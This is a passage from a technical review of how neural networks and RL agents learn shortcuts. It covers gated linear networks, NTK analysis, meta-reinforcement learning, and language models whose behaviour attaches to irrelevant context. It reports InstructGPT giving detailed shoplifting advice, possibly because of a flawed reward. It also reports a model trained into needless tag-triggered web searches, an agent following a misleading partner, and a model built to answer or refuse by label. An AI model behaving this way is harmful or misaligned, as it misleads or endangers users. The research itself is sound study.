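Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several definitions, including the number of linear pieces, the size of the smallest model that can learn the feature, and how easily one can read it from an untrained network. *Position* (2026) reports that networks across model sizes and architectures commonly learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. It also suggests that networks may be biased towards patterns that occur unusually often rather than simple ones, and that these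 frequent patterns happen to be simple in the data people collect.

The rule "a key is valuable" is simpler than the gated rule and right in more situations, so either explanation predicts that an agent will learn it first. If frequency matters, designers can change the outcome by changing the training levels.

### Counting the paths through a weight

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out how frequency affects learning in *gated linear networks*. These networks' layers only multiply and add, but gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input. The gates let it treat the same object differently in different contexts, which a purely linear network can't do in general. The researchers set the gates themselves, so they could calculate how the weights would change during training.

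In the main example, a network must connect each of M kinds of input to each of M kinds of output, much like translating between M languages through a common code. Each kind of input and each kind of output has its own weights, but every route between them passes through the same hidden weights.

With M = 7 there are 49 routes. If training pairs each input with 4 outputs, it covers 7 × 4 = 28 of them. An input weight lies on the 4 trained routes that start from its input, while a hidden weight lies on all 28.

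Gradient descent adds up the corrections from every path that a weight lies on. If each trained route supplies 1/28 of the examples, a hidden weight receives 28 × 1/28 = 1 unit of correction for every 4 × 1/28 = 1/7 that an input weight receives. The equations for learning are then

τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) × B₂B₁ × [S − B₂B₁²D]

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² × [S − B₂B₁²D]

B₁ is the strength of both the input and output weights, which start out equal and stay equal. B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights, and τ sets the pace of learning. A network has one such pair of equations for each pattern it learns.

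The term in brackets is the remaining error. S measures how strongly the input pattern is associated with the correct output, D measures how much the input pattern varies, and B₂B₁² is the combined strength of the three layers. Learning stops when that strength reaches S/D. The term before the brackets is the product of the other two weights on the path, because changing one weight has more effect when the others are strong. The factor 1/M comes from the path count, 4/28.

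If S and D are both 1 and both strengths start at 0.1, B₂ at first grows seven times as fast as B₁. This advantage then shrinks, because a stronger hidden weight also makes the input weights change faster. Training ends with B₂ at about 1.9 and B₁ at about 0.7.

The network also handled the 21 routes left out of training, because every input had been trained to produce the common code and every output to decode it.

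### Shared and separate pathways in one network

A network could also solve this task with a separate pathway for each route. To compare the two solutions, Saxe and colleagues let P routes share each hidden pathway and trained all M² routes. The factor that scales learning speed becomes √P/M² for the input weights and P/M² for the hidden weights. With M = 7 and no sharing (P = 1), both factors are 1/49. With full sharing (P = 49), they are 1/7 and 1, so the shared hidden weights start out learning 49 times as fast as separate ones.

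Shared and separate pathways in the same network learn from the same error. The shared pathway removes most of that error early, leaving the separate pathways little to learn from while they are still weak. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. In a network with ten kinds of input and output, the shared pathway reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the routes between them. They found a similar threshold in image tasks with up to 10,000 combinations of altered pictures and rearranged labels.

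Variety alone may not teach an agent when a key is useful. If keys open chests in seven kinds of maze, all seven contribute to a weight for "a key is valuable", but a weight specific to one kind of maze gets contributions only from that kind. Adding more kinds of maze therefore strengthens the context-free feature first.

However, the shared pathway can remove all the error only if the same answer is right in every context, as it was in this task. On levels with surplus keys, a value that ignores context leaves some error, which training can use to learn a gate.

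### Units that work in all contexts but one

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied a task where giving the same answer in every context does leave an error. A network received one of eight objects and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties in that context. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one.

The researchers trained an ordinary ReLU network, whose units act as their own gates by switching off when their input is negative. They then found a gated linear network that matched it throughout training and used the match to see what the ReLU units were doing.

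The network first learned a common pathway, active in every context, which gave the average answer. It then learned three more pathways that corrected the average. Each of these was active in two of the three contexts, and no unit was specific to a single context.

Such pathways can still give a context-specific answer. Suppose, for example, that a property should score 1 in context A and 0 in contexts B and C.

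| Pathway | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Active in A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Active in A and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Active in B and C | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is right in every context, so a network can confine a value to A without any unit that responds only in A. But the zeros in B and C depend on contributions that cancel exactly, and these contributions might not cancel in a new context. If only the common pathway were active there, the property would score 1/3.

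Reusing a pathway across contexts makes learning faster because a pathway active in two contexts trains on twice as many examples as one active in a single context. Jarvis and colleagues showed that no other arrangement available to a network with one hidden layer learns this task faster. When they gave a gated network both kinds of pathway, the single-context ones stayed inactive.

The researchers then tried four and five contexts. With C contexts, the network used one common pathway and C other pathways, each active in C − 1 contexts. The researchers conclude that more contexts strengthen the bias towards reuse, since the share of contexts that each of the C pathways serves rises from two-thirds with three contexts to four-fifths with five. But each of these pathways still leaves out exactly one context, so the network continues to distinguish between contexts as their number grows.

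The same pattern might explain why Flesch and colleagues, who mixed two tasks during training, did find units specific to one task. With only two contexts, a unit used in all but one is used in only one.

Adding a second hidden layer increased sharing. The first layer became common to all contexts and did no gating. The second mostly repeated the earlier pattern, though it could have used units that responded to particular combinations of object and context. The common pathway formed after about 500 passes through the data and the context pathways after about 12,000. If training stopped in between, the network would give roughly the average answer in every context.

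The networks eventually learned the context-specific properties, though the deeper networks didn't always learn them perfectly. Each context supplied a third of the examples. A context that supplied 1% would probably take much longer to have an effect, but the researchers didn't test unequal shares.

### When the more complex solution comes first

Networks don't always learn the simplest solution first. Jarvis and colleagues showed this with four points that have three coordinates each. A point is positive when its first two coordinates have opposite signs. This is the XOR problem, and no linear boundary can solve it using those two coordinates alone. The third coordinate is Δ for positive points and −Δ for negative ones, so it lets a linear boundary separate the classes whenever Δ is above zero.

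The time a pathway takes to learn is proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the link between input and answer among the examples that reach it. The linear solution has one pathway for the two positive points and one for the two negative points. Within each pair the first two coordinates cancel out, which leaves only the third, and s = Δ/2. The XOR solution has a separate pathway for each point. Each pathway gets half as many examples but can use all three coordinates, so s = √(1/8 + Δ²/16). The two solutions learn equally fast when

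Δ²/4 = 1/8 + Δ²/16, which gives Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82

The linear solution is faster at Δ = 1, where its s is 0.50 against 0.43 for the XOR solution, but the XOR solution is faster at Δ = 0.5, where its s is 0.375 against 0.25 for the linear one. ReLU networks with 128 hidden units behaved like whichever solution was faster, so at Δ = 0.5 they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

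Training favours features that can be learned quickly. Features shared across many examples are usually learned faster, but a strong signal in a few examples can outweigh a weak one that many examples share. An agent might therefore learn a gate early if the condition is conspicuous and ignoring it brings a large penalty.

The order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses simplified linear networks and finds that ordinary gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, the strongest first. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimizer, learns them all at once and finishes the weaker ones first. This removes one form of simplicity bias, but the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

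### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer the best argument here that more data can overcome a shortcut. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the rule that gives the shortest total description of its training data. The total is the length L of the rule itself, in bits, plus E extra bits for each of N examples to make up for the rule's errors. A complex rule replaces a simple one when

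N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (E_simple − E_complex)

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to the complex rule comes at 10,000 examples. If more varied training environments make the simple rule less reliable and raise the saving to 0.5 bits, the switch comes at 2,000. If both rules are right on every example, as when an agent never encounters a surplus key, the complex rule saves nothing and no amount of data produces the switch.

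In a test of the theory on pictures of handwritten digits in which colour often indicated the correct answer, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training set grew. Across all the experiments, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

More data could also do harm. In another version, the pictures had small watermarks that were specific to their source and closely linked to the answer. To use them, a network had to memorize many patterns. Networks relied on the shape of the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which don't work for pictures from a new source.

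Varied data can also slow training. Paren trained networks on parity problems, where the answer depends on whether a hidden half of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. It trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, for 10,000 steps on an 18-bit problem. The transformer reached 75.7% accuracy on new inputs with 8,000 training examples, but only 50.1%, about chance, with 80,000. With ten times as many steps, it learned the problem perfectly from the larger set.

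In one of Paren's comparisons, a transformer twice as wide did worse than the original when trained for twice as many steps on 30 times as many examples. The number of steps had grown much less than the variety of examples.

Paren also combined five simple features, each right 60% of the time, with a complex one that was always right. Given an endless supply of new examples, plain feedforward networks got better at using the complex feature, but transformers often did worse than when they had only 8,000 examples. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so their design may not explain the whole difference. The results show that more variety doesn't reliably lead a network to the complex feature for the same training time.

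### Why common features keep their influence

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* why rare features, which are learned later than common ones, may not catch up even with more training.

The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that training adjusts independently. In a very wide network, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The network therefore first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, the top eigenfunctions.

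Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training examples fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land. In a simple case, the cluster centres all lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another. A cluster that contains a share π of the examples then has

λ = π + v, and weight in the final output = π / (π + v)

where v is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose two common clusters each contain 45% of the examples, two rare ones each contain 5%, and v is 0.1. The common clusters have an eigenvalue of 0.55 and a final weight of 0.82, compared with 0.15 and 0.33 for the rare ones. Their features are learned almost four times as fast and end up with about two and a half times the influence.

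The final weights describe a network that has finished training, so longer training doesn't change them. If v were zero, every cluster would have a weight of 1.

In this theory, the bias remains even when the network is infinitely wide. But a linear network can't represent a gate at any width, so we can't infer from the theory whether a wide nonlinear network would learn one.

Lim and colleagues also examined ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They used its test predictions to identify by hand the "shortcut labels" it seemed to have learned. These labels matched the top eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. This agrees with the theory, though they had chosen the labels to fit the network's behaviour.

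### Confining a value or transferring it

If sharing features spreads a learned value too widely, large initial weights are one way to stop the sharing. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data while hardly changing its random initial features, so different inputs keep separate representations.

Saxe and colleagues trained networks from a range of initial weights. All of the networks learned the routes they were trained on, but only those with small initial weights developed a shared code and could handle routes they had never seen.

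Large initial weights don't reliably prevent shortcuts either. Lim and colleagues calculated eigenvalues for networks whose features hardly change, and common features still dominate in those networks. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, and their networks relied entirely on the simple feature every time.

Suppose an agent trains on 28 of the 49 combinations of seven kinds of maze and seven colours of key, and keys are useful in all 28. A network with shared features will also value keys in the other 21, while one with a separate pathway for each combination will have learned nothing about them. The training data are the same whether or not keys are useful in those 21. Sharing gives the right value if they are, but otherwise produces the same mistake as collecting surplus keys.

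All these experiments are supervised, with fixed right answers, so applying their results to a value function is an inference. A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an inflated value for keys also raises the estimates for situations that lead to keys. But an agent that overvalues keys will also collect more of them and may run into more situations where they are useless. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

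An agent could avoid the trade-off by sharing the gate across mazes too. In the forecast k + w·max(0, k − c), for k keys and c chests, the weight w adjusts the value of surplus keys in every maze, including new ones. But if only 1% of training situations have surplus keys, w is updated about a hundredth as often as a weight that applies to every key. Adding more kinds of maze doesn't change that ratio if the share stays at 1%, but increasing the share would raise it.

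## Agents that infer their task from experience

In the Keys and Chests mazes, the agent could in principle see whether another key was useful, because the keys and chests were on the screen. Other conditions are hidden. For example, keys may open chests in one maze and do nothing in another that looks identical, so the agent can find out only by trying a key.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents for problems of this kind. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the general aim as extracting knowledge from many related tasks so that a model can adapt to a new one with little data. In the memory-based version, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and the agent infers which task it is in from its recent observations, actions and rewards. This process is called *in-context task inference*.

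### Learning to learn with a memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, introduced one of the standard methods. It works as follows:

1. The training program draws a task at random, such as a maze with a target in an unknown place.
2. The agent plays several episodes of that task. At each step, the network receives the current situation, the agent's last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
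3. The network updates its memory, a list of numbers, at every step and keeps it from one episode to the next.
4. After the last episode, the program wipes the memory and draws a new task.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole series of episodes.

In the maze, the best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones. The agent must use its memory to do this, because the target moves whenever the task changes.

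Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. They compared it with the Gittins index, a hand-designed calculation that is optimal for a closely related problem. The table gives the average total reward.

| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
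| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The learned strategy did clearly worse than the Gittins index only on the largest problem. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, it matched those choices there too. The network therefore had enough capacity for the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

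### Why the agent ends up close to Bayesian inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this training produces good inference. Suppose that two tasks can produce the same history up to a certain step. The network receives the same inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same output. The output with the smallest average error is a compromise between the right answers for the two tasks, weighted by how often each task lies behind that history in training. Those weights are the ones that Bayes' rule gives:

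P(task | history and new observation) ∝ P(task | history) × P(new observation | task, history)

Before the agent has seen anything, a task's probability is its share of the training tasks. The network learns to approximate this rule because doing so reduces the error.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested small networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough to have a known best solution. The networks had 32 units per layer for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits. After training, their behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the ideal agent.

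The researchers also compared the networks' memories with the ideal agent's record of the evidence. They could accurately translate a network's memory into that record, but they were less accurate when they tried to translate the record into the network's memory. They suspect that the networks keep irrelevant details, such as the order of coin tosses when only the numbers of heads and tails matter.

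Mikulik and colleagues note that a network must be large enough to distinguish every state of evidence that the ideal agent does. Their result also depends on training reaching the best solution, which may not happen in more complex tasks.

### How a belief gates the value of a key

For an agent of this kind, the value of a situation s after a history h is

V(s, h) = Σ P(i | h) × V_i(s, h)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks i, and V_i is the future reward the agent would collect on average if it were in task i.

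Suppose 90% of an agent's training tasks are type A and 10% are type B. In A, eight out of nine keys open a chest with a reward of 9/8, so the average reward per key is 1. In B, no key opens anything. A useless key is nine times as likely in B as in A, so each one the agent finds divides the odds that the task is type A by nine.

| Useless keys found | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Expected reward from the next key |
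|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 to 81 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

As the agent encounters useless keys, the value it assigns to a key falls from 0.9 to almost nothing, even though the key looks the same and the weights don't change. If a key works, the agent can rule out B, and the value rises to 1. The value therefore depends on the agent's belief about which task it is in. An agent without memory could only assign every key the average value, 0.9, even after a hundred useless ones.

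The last column leaves out the value of finding out which task the agent is in. Suppose fetching a key takes time worth 0.2. After two useless keys, fetching a third loses 0.1 on average. But the third key has a 9% chance of working, which would show that the agent is in A, where every further key brings a net gain of 0.8. If two more keys are within reach, that chance is worth about 0.14, which outweighs the loss and makes fetching the third key the better choice. An agent that keeps collecting keys for a while after they stop working may therefore be experimenting sensibly.

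### What helped the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied this approach on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, moves around three-dimensional worlds with a first-person view. Objects in these worlds can transform each other. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The rules vary between tasks, and the agent often can't see them in full. An object that leads to the goal in one task may be useless in another, so the agent has to work out each object's instrumental value as it plays.

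With more episodes to practise in, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In a hand-designed task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA began by trying different combinations of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. In later episodes it collected the right objects and combined them more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

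The researchers varied several parts of the system separately.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million parameters in the main part | Larger networks scored higher, especially with more episodes |
| Memory length | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory scored higher, especially with more episodes |
| Type of memory | A plain recurrent network, or one that can look up stored moments | Networks that could look up stored moments adapted far better |
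| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for the larger network |
| Choice of training tasks | Random, or tasks at the edge of the agent's ability | Choosing tasks gave much higher scores |

Larger networks and longer memory helped most on the tasks where the agents did worst. This is some of the best evidence that larger networks and more varied training data keep learned value confined to the contexts where it holds, because both helped in a setting where an object's usefulness changes from task to task. The larger network also gained more from the larger pool of training tasks. The team takes this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool, even one with 200 million tasks.

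These comparisons are limited because the team trained one agent per setting and compared only two pool sizes. The largest network was not always the best choice when the team took the amount of computation into account. The team also measured scores and didn't examine the value estimates, so there is only indirect evidence that AdA mostly avoided overvaluing useless objects.

AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, it had to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in its training world. Even billions of tasks may contain very few examples of an object being useful in a particular way.

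### When a model stops recalling old tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) studies how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. It uses a much simpler problem, in which the model is given examples produced by a hidden formula and has to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of formulas in training but kept the total number of training sequences the same.

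When trained on up to about 64 formulas, the model behaved like an ideal Bayesian learner that considers only those formulas. It did as well as possible on them but could solve new ones only when trained on many more. For small transformers, the threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 formulas, above which learning looked much the same as with an unlimited supply. Training for four times as long made little difference to these results.

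The ideal learner fails on new formulas because it considers only the ones used in training. Suppose the training formulas multiply the input by either 1 or 3, and a new one multiplies it by 1.8. As examples accumulate, the ideal learner becomes more and more certain that the multiplier is 1, the closer of the two. A model above the threshold can do better on the new formula because it departs from the best strategy for the training formulas.

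This is stronger generalization than Ortega and colleagues' theory guarantees, and variety in the training data produced it. But the new formulas were the same kind as the old ones, and the threshold applies to one regression problem, so we can't use it to work out how many kinds of maze an agent needs.

### New families of tasks

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole families of tasks that were absent from training, using the simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. The METTA agent's memory is a small model that keeps training as the agent acts, even during the test. The agent succeeded in over half of its attempts at the new families and outperformed the other methods, including RL², by up to about 40 percentage points.

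The researchers suggest that the self-training memory produces this advantage, but one of their experiments casts doubt on that. When they switched off the memory's updates on the ten-family version of the benchmark, performance on the new families hardly changed. In that benchmark the agent can see the position of its goal, so it mainly has to recognise the type of task. The updates mattered much more when the goal was hidden. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, agents without updates were still doing worse than agents with them after 25 episodes.

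METTA's result shows that an agent can infer tasks outside the families used in training. However, success rates don't show whether its value estimates were right, and nearly half of the attempts may have failed.

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, deal with value more directly. Their agents learn from recorded experience. A network condenses some of this experience into a description of the task, z, and the value function takes z as an input along with the current situation. The researchers prove that

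error in value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward. ε_R is the error in predicting rewards, and ε_P is the error in predicting what happens next. Each is the sum of three parts, which come from simplifying the situation, from an inaccurate model of the task, and from inferring the wrong task.

With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the predicted reward can throw off the value by as much as 1, even with no other errors. So an agent that slightly misjudges whether keys work in the current maze could badly misestimate their long-term value. A larger network might reduce the first two parts of the error by modelling each task better. It can reduce the third only if the agent's experience identifies the task and the network has been trained to infer the task from that experience.

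Nakhaei and colleagues trained agents on 20 tasks and tested them on 10 similar tasks and 10 outside the training range. They report that agents generalised better when the task description had to help predict several steps ahead.

### A partner that was always right

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. The agent earned 1 point for the first sphere it entered and for each correct sphere after that, and lost 1 point for each wrong one. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The bot disappeared at random moments, so the agent also learned to remember the order.

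Following the bot earns nothing in itself. It is a means, and it is useful only if the bot goes to the right spheres.

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. In 100 tests in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, the agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its past rewards as an input. Shah and colleagues plot the average scores without stating the figures. They note that an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1. Under the scoring rules, following the anti-expert through ten spheres earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8.

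The agent's training was highly varied. The program changed the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often it disappeared. But the bot still had the right order.

This variety may even have made the agent more dependent on the expert bot. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained only in small, flat worlds with four spheres learned to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by itself by testing different spheres. When the training program gradually made the worlds larger, the agent never reached that final stage. The program made the tasks harder whenever the agent was learning well from the bot, so they stayed difficult to solve alone.

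The agent in the small worlds shows that such a network can learn to use its own rewards to find the order, at least in an easy setting. A lack of capacity therefore probably doesn't fully explain the failure with the anti-expert. But neither team reports testing agents of different sizes with a misleading partner.

The agent may not have been able to find the order alone in a large world, in which case part of the problem was a lack of skill. The training figures support this. The program kept the agent's reliance on the expert at a level that implies the agent earned at most about a quarter of the expert's score when alone, assuming it never outscored the expert. Even so, the agent could have stopped following and stood still, which would have earned more.

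The agent may also have learned to respond to penalties by following the expert more closely. In training, a penalty near the expert probably meant that the agent had strayed into the wrong sphere, so this was the best response. With the anti-expert, the same response leads to more penalties.

### Why more evidence may not help

Bayes' rule multiplies a task's earlier probability by how well the task explains the new evidence, so a task with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. In the key example, the chance of ten useless keys in a row in a task of type A is about 1 in 3.5 billion. But an ideal agent trained only on tasks of type A has no other task to consider, so it would still expect the next key to yield 1.

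A small probability is very different from zero, because a few observations can outweigh it. If one training task in a million were of type B, seven useless keys would be enough to make B the more likely explanation. Or suppose one training partner in a thousand had been wrong, and penalties were nine times as likely with a wrong partner as with a right one. Four penalties would be enough for the ideal agent to conclude that its partner was probably wrong.

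Ortega and colleagues give a general bound for prediction. The total extra loss from not knowing the task at the start is at most log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the task's share of training. The limit is about 7 bits for a task that makes up 1% of training and 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth. There is no limit for a task absent from training.

A real agent will probably need to see a rare task in more than one in a million training examples to learn it, because ignoring a task that rare barely hurts its training performance, just as ignoring rare distinguishing levels does.

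The theory doesn't prove that the agent had to keep following the anti-expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour on inputs absent from its training depends on how it generalises. The transformers trained on thousands of formulas generalised well to new ones. The sphere agent trained with many worlds and many orders, but not with a comparable range of right and wrong partners. A larger network might come closer to the ideal agent for the training tasks, but the ideal agent would also follow its partner.

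According to Shah and colleagues, the team that trained the agent suggested the most direct remedy, which is to use a wider range of bots as partners so that the agent learns when to copy and when not to. A Bayes-optimal agent acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) proposes changing the training so that agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, which might also help with possibilities the designers didn't think of. The method worked in basic decision-making experiments. An agent trained this way might become cautious after a run of unexpected penalties, even if it had never had a partner that was wrong.

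## Language models: large networks that tie behaviour to the wrong context

Language models also infer their task from context, with far larger networks and far broader training data than the game-playing agents had. A large language model can have a thousand times as many parameters as the main part of AdA's largest network, and it first learns to predict text on almost every subject that people write about. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), often with reinforcement learning.

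Large language models are very good at making their behaviour depend on context, but that context sometimes has nothing to do with whether the behaviour is useful.

### A question when nothing is unknown

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021. Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of any unknowns. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, and gave the right answer after the user replied that 6 was 6.

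Asking a question, like fetching a key, is a means to an end, and it helps only if a value is missing. Two rules fit all ten examples: "ask for every unknown value" and "ask for every unknown value, but always ask at least one question". They differ only when nothing is unknown, and no example covered that case. However, the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher therefore had, in words, the information missing from the examples, which the key-collecting agent never had, but it still followed the pattern in the examples.

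Shah and colleagues tested only one language model, Gopher, and designed the task to bring out the failure, so their result doesn't show how common the failure is or whether model size affects it. Far more capable models have since replaced Gopher.

They also describe a possible case that nobody designed. InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a shop. It may have trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" was always the right rule. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers too, in which case the reward was wrong and the model learned the behaviour it was rewarded for.

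### A tag that sets off needless searches

A more recent experiment is more like the key mazes, because it used reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final result. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run Python code. Its training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for searching.

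The researchers attached a tag to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. They tried three tags, each in a separate training run: a source label that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of these tags affects whether a question needs a search. After training, the researchers gave the model the same mathematics problems with and without the tag. The table shows how often it searched.

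| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems. The largest increase in searches was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. In models trained without tags, adding one at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points.

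The model hardly ever searched on untagged mathematics problems, so it had not come to value searching everywhere. It had learned to search only in some contexts, but whether it searched depended partly on the tag.

Some of these searches did little harm, because a model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. A developer who looked only at final answers could easily miss the searches. The answer-format instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

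### Which tags took hold

When Yang and colleagues reversed the arrangement, the effect nearly disappeared. They attached tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems, then checked whether the models used needless code on factual questions. The tags raised the use of code by at most 5.2 points, and by at most 1.4 points more than they did in models trained without tags.

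The researchers attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each tool. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a model comes to rely on a tag only once it can use the tool reliably, and that models may therefore become more susceptible to such shortcuts as they become more capable.

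The wording of the tag also mattered. When the researchers put programming tags on the factual questions, needless searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. The tags with a larger effect either suggested looking something up or, like the answer markers, often appear in systems that retrieve documents. The model had presumably learned those associations from its earlier training on text. If so, broad data made the shortcut easier to learn, because training on the 1,000 questions only had to strengthen an existing link.

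The evidence about competence is weaker because the model improved with only one of the two tools, so any other difference between searching and coding could also explain the result. Each figure also comes from a single training run. A more convincing test would be to train the model until it also improved at mathematics, then check whether the programming tags began to have an effect.

### How many exceptions it took

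Yang and colleagues also tested how many exceptions would break the link. They used the answer-format instruction and varied the share of tagged questions that were factual.

| Tagged questions that fitted the pattern | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
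| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect was clear when 20% of the tagged questions were exceptions and largely vanished at 30%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change most of the agent's behaviour. The difference may be partly due to the language model's very short training. It had 30 updates of 64 questions each, or about two passes through the data, which left little time to learn from the exceptions. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold would be the same for other tags or in longer training.

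They also found a remedy that didn't involve changing the questions. A second language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, meaning that a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without it. The reward became

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without the tag, and its accuracy on them didn't fall.

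It isn't obvious why this worked. If every tagged question was factual, as in the main experiment, the model never saw a tagged mathematics problem in training, so it was never penalised for the mistake itself. It can only have been penalised for other tool calls, such as searches for facts that the judge expected a competent model to know. The model may have learned to search only when it needed to, or it may have learned to search less. It is unclear which, because the scores reported for this remedy are all for mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well.

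### The same questions under two labels

The tag only made needless searches more likely, but an irrelevant condition can also control a behaviour completely. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, though they built their model to make it possible.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice and as Bob about half the time each.

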